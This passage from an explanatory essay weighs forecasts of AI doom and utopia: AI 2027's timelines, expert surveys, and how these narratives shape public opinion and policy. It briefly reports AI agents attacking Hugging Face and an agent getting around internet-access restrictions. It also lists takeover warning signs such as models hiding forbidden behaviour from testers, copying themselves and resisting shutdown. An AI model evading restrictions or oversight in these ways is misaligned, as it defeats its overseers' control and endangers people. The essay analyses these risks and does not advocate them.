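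The chain also describes only one route to disaster. Suppose AI takeover, an AI-enabled coup and gradual disempowerment each had a 5% chance of causing a permanent disaster. If they were independent, the chance of avoiding all three would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, leaving about a 14% chance of at least one. But they share some causes, such as very capable AI and weak oversight, so they would tend to happen in the same possible futures, and the combined risk would be lower than 14%, though never lower than 5%.

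### Why detail is persuasive

Stories tend to make scenarios seem more likely than they are. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all, but people often judge that they are, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed at a forecasting conference in 1982 that adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. They asked one group of professionals how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break in relations would occur. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although the second scenario could not happen without the first. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

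Readers can make the same mistake with AI scenarios. A story with 20 details, each 90% likely and independent of the others, has only a 12% chance of being entirely right. Yet readers may find it more believable than the bare claim that AI could escape control, because the story explains how. The ending can still be more likely than the story, since many other stories can end the same way.

### Grading *AI 2027*

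*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed scenario of this kind. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. Another author, Eli Lifland, says in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote it because they didn't think anyone had worked through a good scenario from start to finish.

In the story, an American company develops an AI in March 2027 that programs better than any person, and AI then speeds up its own development. China steals one of the company's models, and a leaked memo causes a public outcry. A small committee must vote on whether to slow down. In one ending it doesn't slow down, and misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a few people keep control of AI. Even if people keep control, power would by default go to a group of technology oligarchs and government officials, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing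 AI 2027* calls "technofeudalism". The theft, the leak and the close vote make the story exciting, so what Bostrom calls good-story bias may make it seem more likely than it is.

The title can also mislead. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year for an intelligence explosion, but his median date had already moved to 2028. If the chances were 20% for 2027, 18% for 2028, 15% for 2029 and the rest later, 2027 would be the most likely year, but the explosion would probably happen after that.

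Unlike most stories about the future, *AI 2027* makes claims that people can check as time passes. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment published in February 2026, found that the quantities the scenario forecast were advancing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the events it described were on schedule. At that pace, the AI that outperforms every programmer would arrive around March 2028, a year later than forecast.

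That is a respectable result for a detailed forecast about a fast-moving technology. But the authors graded their own forecast, and they could check only its earliest predictions. Getting test scores roughly right for 2025 lends little support to a claim about machines killing people in 2030.

The sharpest criticism came from the pseudonymous writer titotal, who examined the mathematical model behind the dates. One version assumed that each doubling in the length of the tasks AI could do would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that 3.65, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The model therefore predicts AI that can do tasks of any length in under four years, however weak the AI is at the start, so the early date comes almost entirely from that assumption.

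The authors have since rebuilt the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of programming about three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because it projects less help from AI before that point. Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier, and another update that year moved them slightly earlier again. By November, the group had published a post subtitled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

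Forecasters are right to change their forecasts when the evidence changes. But if a new model can move the forecast date by several years, and a few months of news can move it back, the uncertainty must be at least that large. A government planning for 2027 should therefore also plan for 2035.

### Are there forecasts for democracy?

Democracy has received much less attention. The best forecast comes from the institute's survey of May and June 2026, which asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would count as authoritarian in 2040. Two do now, China and Russia. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected little change. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also count as authoritarian.

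This doesn't necessarily mean that AI would cause the change, since countries are already becoming less democratic for other reasons. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that measures democracy, found that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were moving towards autocracy in 2025. They included the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy, which are three of the eight. The forecast also depends on the index it uses, which counts India as a democracy. V-Dem has for years classed India as an electoral autocracy.

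According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Since a large financial loss alone would count, the result can't be read as a forecast about elections. The concentration of power was one of only five risks that stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed affordable safeguards.

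In the AI Impacts survey, about 70% of researchers said the use of AI by authoritarian governments to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern. Fewer than half said the same about powerful AI with badly chosen goals, yet most research on probabilities concerns this second danger. None of these studies estimates the chance that a few people will rule forever, which is the political disaster that would count as existential.

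### Are there forecasts for utopia?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median researcher in the first AI Impacts survey gave a 20% chance that machines able to do every task would have an extremely good effect on humanity in the long run, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

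"Extremely good" could mean almost anything, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* asked about things people can measure. These are the median expert's forecasts:

| Measure | Recent figure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
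| Life expectancy in the United States | 79 | 85 in 2100 | 95 in 2100 |

The experts also expected rapid progress to raise economic growth in rich countries from about 2% a year to 5% in 2050. They expected growth of close to 6% in poorer countries, far below the 20% in Amodei's dream scenario.

These would be wonderful improvements, but 16 extra years of life by the end of the century is far less than the doubled lifespan he hopes for. Several thought that poverty and weak health systems would still stop treatments from reaching people.

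The panellists expected happiness to change least. On a scale from 0 to 10, people around the world rated their lives at 5.44 on average in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 were only 5.5 to 5.6, whether AI advanced quickly or slowly. Some panellists pointed out that the rating had barely moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. Others feared that few people would share the new wealth, or that many would lose their sense of purpose.

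Past trends are of little use for forecasting Bostrom's solved world, where people could alter their own minds. None of the surveys here includes a question about how likely that world is.

### What would change the estimates?

Waiting to see whether humanity goes extinct is a poor way to test estimates of the risk. Someone might think the chance of extinction this decade is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, their confidence in the 10% estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because survival was likely under both estimates. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to learn from it.

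Earlier steps in a scenario provide better evidence. One event that would have changed minds in the institute's study of disagreement was independent testers finding that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 fell short of this, since people managed to contain them. Other signs are possible for each scenario:

| Scenario | Would raise the estimate | Would lower the estimate |
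|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Newer models hide forbidden behaviour better than testers can detect it | Auditors reliably find secret goals, and newer models break fewer rules |
| A timetable like that of *AI 2027* | AI does nearly all of a company's programming, and progress speeds up sharply | AI does that work, but progress stays steady |
| Lasting rule by a few | A leader uses AI to replace soldiers or officials who refuse orders | Rival institutions keep equally capable AI, and courts can still stop a leader |
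| Utopia | New treatments pass trials sooner, and death rates fall in poor countries too | Laboratories make more discoveries, but health and poverty follow their old trends |

A smaller disaster would be harder to interpret. The median expert in the institute's survey gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Such an event should raise estimates of something worse, because it would prove that AI can do serious harm, but it could also frighten governments into effective regulation, which should lower those estimates. The forecasters disagreed about whether such a warning would prevent a larger catastrophe.

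### Using a scenario without a probability

Even when nobody can trust a scenario's probability, people can use it to test a plan. The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how the American and Chinese governments might delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the right questions are whether each step would work, who would have to agree to it and what would happen if one side cheated.

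Some measures help in several scenarios. The independent audits proposed as a safeguard against hidden loyalties might also find a dangerous goal that arose by accident. The case for them therefore doesn't depend on knowing whether an AI takeover or a coup is more likely.

Other measures reduce one danger and increase another. A single government AI project could end the race between companies, but it would also give a would-be dictator one organisation to capture. Whether such a measure is worth taking depends on how likely each danger is. That is unknown, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer measures that people can undo, such as a licence that expires unless a legislature renews it, over a permanent monopoly.

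## What does talk of doom or utopia do to public opinion and policy?

A scenario can affect people's lives even if it never comes true, because governments pass laws and companies spend money with it in mind. Critics of warnings about extinction think these warnings have already done harm by distracting people from what AI does now, such as making biased decisions and spreading falsehoods. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said Bostrom's and Tegmark's books contain wonderful stories, which makes their scenarios easy to discuss but doesn't make them the greatest risk.

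Britain's House of Lords has said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article argues that both sides of this debate tend to overlook poorer countries. Kenya, for example, had misinformation wars before modern chatbots existed.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

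Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract ordinary people from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

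The headlines about extinction led readers to rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table compares these readers' ratings of present harms with the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
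| They would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them had been false, three or four would probably have passed the usual 5% test by luck.

The fall of 0.42 is the only result that favours the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't reappear in the third experiment, whose published figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points was unlikely. But that experiment recruited only Americans, while half the participants in the second were British, so the headlines may have had a different effect in Britain.

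Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically draw attention away from present ones. The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. They couldn't measure the effect of years of coverage, because the control group had lived through that coverage too.

Readers can also easily worry about two things at once, whereas legislatures, newspapers and foundations have limited time, space and money. The experiments therefore can't show whether talk of extinction has displaced other subjects there. Cremer and Kemp (2021) calculated in *Democratising Risk* that the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, not all of it about existential risk. A critic who calls this a distraction would have to show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on AI's present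 harms, rather than to malaria nets or pandemic research.

A British decision comes closer to showing that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the government mainly cited weapons, cyberattacks and crime, so it isn't clear that talk of extinction was the reason for the change.

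### What does the public expect?

Public concern about AI in the United States rose sharply in 2023 and then levelled off. In August 2023, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 38% in December 2022, according to the Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). The letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction both appeared in those months, but millions of people also used ChatGPT for the first time, so the polls can't show what worried people. In 2025 the figure was 50%, although the warnings had continued, which suggests that repeating them did little to increase concern.

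Americans find hopes for AI in medicine more believable than hopes for AI in elections. In Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 44% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, but only 9% expected a positive effect on elections. Among AI experts, 84% expected a positive effect on medical care and 11% on elections. Americans' worries about deepfakes in the 2026 midterms suggest that their pessimism about elections has lasted.

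Some people who campaign for AI regulation also criticise talk of extinction, because they think it doesn't move anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the end of humanity to their own lives. Their tests supported the view that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. The researchers work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, so they know the practical problem well, but raising concern in a test is much easier than getting people to join a movement. If they are right, warnings of extinction may influence the general public less than supporters hope or critics fear.

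### A small field deciding for everyone

Public opinion may matter less if the people who define the danger advise governments directly. This is the main worry of Cremer and Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that helped establish the study of existential risk.

Some critics call Bostrom's approach "techno-utopian" because it combines three beliefs: that people should explore becoming posthuman, that the total amount of happiness matters regardless of whose it is, and that effects on the distant future can matter most. Few people seem to hold all three. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. In the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 member survey, 90% of respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

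Yet the field has influence far beyond its size. By 2021 a report by the UN Secretary-General had discussed existential risk, and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had cited Ord. Much of the field's money came from technology billionaires. In *Democratising Risk*, a later version of the argument, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the elites whose interests the field serves are also helping to create the risks.

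Cremer and Kemp worry most about emergency powers. The more frightening a danger is, the more a government can justify doing to prevent it, and few dangers are more frightening than extinction. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions supported mass surveillance long afterwards. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Neither example involves AI, but both show how the response to a real danger can weaken democracy.

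They propose that citizens' assemblies consider the field's proposals before governments adopt them. They argue that diverse groups make better decisions, and that ordinary citizens are often more cautious than their governments, for instance about using nuclear weapons. An assembly is well suited to deciding how much risk people should accept, but it would still depend on experts for facts such as whether a particular AI model has a hidden goal.

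Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be right. Part of their criticism is also out of date. In 2021 they complained that scholars of existential risk rarely asked how to stop dangerous technologies. The open letters of 2023 and 2025 tried to stop them, and the 2025 letter also made public support a condition, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp wanted.

The book chapter *Endgame Philosophy* criticises Bostrom for leaving out genocide, which scholars of existential risk have mostly ignored. It argues that genocide belongs in their field because its perpetrators want to remake humanity permanently. In 2013 Bostrom complained that a database held more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. A similar search for the chapter in 2020 found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 7,166 on genocide. The chapter also criticises his lists of disasters for reading like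 a briefing for officials and leaving little room for debate. That is a fair criticism of the lists, though his later papers spend much longer on objections.

### Are doom and utopia the same idea?

Harsher critics treat the people who fear superintelligence and those who long for it as members of one movement. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), introduces a 2024 paper by the institute's founder, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They trace the race for AGI to seven overlapping sets of ideas, whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these ideas to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children.

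Torres thinks the rival camps have nearly the same vision of the future. They disagree about whether AGI will save or destroy humanity, but both treat it as the event on which everything else depends. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, shares the critics' low opinion of these ideas but thinks both camps are sincere.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that nobody can build a safe system whose uses are undefined, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but they can't test a machine for every task anyone might give it. This argument doesn't depend on ideology. It also has a lot in common with the warnings that Gebru and Torres criticise, since Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that tests on today's systems can show how a more powerful one will behave.

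Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the two camps can share assumptions without sharing the same politics. Both expect the future to become very strange soon and AI to be among the technologies that decide it. Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, such as that voters should choose their leaders, yet their politics differ. Many people worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the galaxy. Brennan also notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On that question, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky, who wants to stop, than Yudkowsky is to anyone who wants to speed up.

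The history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were committed eugenicists, but scientists who reject eugenics still use correlation because it works. Whether an AI agent stayed within its limits likewise doesn't depend on what the investigators believe about space colonies. Origins matter more when a claim rests mainly on personal judgement, as many estimates of extinction risk do, because people who share a background may make the same mistakes. They matter most for goals. If a small group has chosen a posthuman future for everyone, others can reasonably ask where that goal came from and who agreed to it.

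Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual, because anyone who expected AI to kill everyone within 30 years would worry, whatever their philosophy. That is right about whether to worry, but philosophy affects what to do next more than Brennan recognizes. In Bostrom's waiting model, people who agree about the risk can still differ by more than a century on how long to wait, depending on whether they count future generations.

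### Pictures that steer institutions

Researchers who study science and society use the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for visions of the future that shape what institutions do. Sheila Jasanoff defines them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. Unlike a story that is only popular, an imaginary has budgets, offices and laws behind it, which make the future it describes easier to pursue and other futures harder to consider.

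Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three visions of AI by analysing a manifesto for each.

| Manifesto | Future it describes | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | A misaligned superintelligence wipes out humanity | Governments, by agreeing on a global "off switch" |
| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Technology and free markets bring ever-growing abundance | Entrepreneurs, with little regulation |
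| *Research Philosophy*, by DAIR | Technology serves people whom it has usually harmed or ignored | Communities, which may refuse to build a system at all |

Oldenburg and Papyshev think all three make the future look fixed unless people adopt the remedy on offer. They want governments to watch what AI actually does and adjust the rules as they learn. This makes sense for harms that people can see and repair, but it offers little protection if the first disaster kills everyone. They also call the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fatalistic, which seems unfair, because the institute is urging people to act, much like a doctor who warns that an illness will be fatal without treatment.

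Visions of the future can also commit governments to a course that is hard to change. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Once a government has promised a revolution and spent money on it, it needs the revolution to happen, and admitting doubts becomes harder.

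*WHO and artificial intelligence* distinguishes "strong" narratives, about superintelligence or the transformation of society, from less dramatic "weak" ones about particular uses. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of AI as a normal technology is closer to the weak narratives, but it has become influential enough to compete with the strong ones.

### From pictures to policy

Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they can't explain how these ideas reach policymakers. A law may use the same words as a manifesto because its drafters read the manifesto, because a lobbyist supplied the words, or because the same event prompted both. The order of events can rule out some of these explanations.

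In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that applied special rules to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, on the theory that more computing power means more danger. Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. His replacement order stated that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence", as Oldenburg and Papyshev report. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, so the election explains the timing better than any new evidence about AI.

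A California law signed in September 2025 keeps the threshold of 10^26 calculations. It requires the largest developers of models above that threshold to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The law covers disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, including those caused by a model that evades its developer's control. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

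Both states had settled their laws before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack can't have caused them. The warnings are a more likely cause, since the laws concern the kinds of disaster they describe. Lobbying helps to explain why the laws are fairly mild. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, which Hinton and Musk had supported and OpenAI and Meta had opposed. Some academics had opposed it too, so company pressure may not have been decisive, but the law that replaced it relies much more on disclosure.

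Talk of doom or utopia is sometimes inseparable from lobbying. In August 2025 Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund, Leading the Future, which had more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI rules. Andreessen's manifesto provides the argument for this campaign, and his firm also has a financial motive because of its investments.

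The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came after warnings and incidents. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace. By 14 September Trump had dismissed guardrails, saying the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord, which AP describes in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Each company promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the accord.

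In July 2023, two months after the statement on extinction, Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies, although no comparable incident had happened. Warnings and a sympathetic president were apparently enough. The incidents may help to explain why a president who disliked guardrails signed a similar agreement in 2026. But people understood those incidents through older scenarios. The accord's title refers to superintelligence, even though an agent that slips past an internet filter could count as an ordinary security failure.

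The companies also had their own reasons to sign, since a promise they can break restricts them less than a law. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules earlier the same month. Interviews with officials and early drafts of the accord would be better evidence than the dates.

### The race with China

Trump has continued to present AI as a race. Three days before signing the accord, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to AP's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026). The argument for racing is that any slowdown would hand China the lead. This argument is useful to companies that oppose regulation, but it would still be right if China kept going at full speed and a short lead were enough to dominate the world.

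The belief can also help make itself true. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. If each government is sure the other will never slow down, each has a reason to speed up and then sees the other's speed as proof that it was right. Yet the day before Trump's remark, the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, so neither was acting as if cooperation were impossible.

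Rivals have given up a military technology before. Cremer and Kemp mention that the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such techniques, and research on them seems to have declined. Weather weapons were much easier to give up than AI would be, though, because they never offered as much power or profit.
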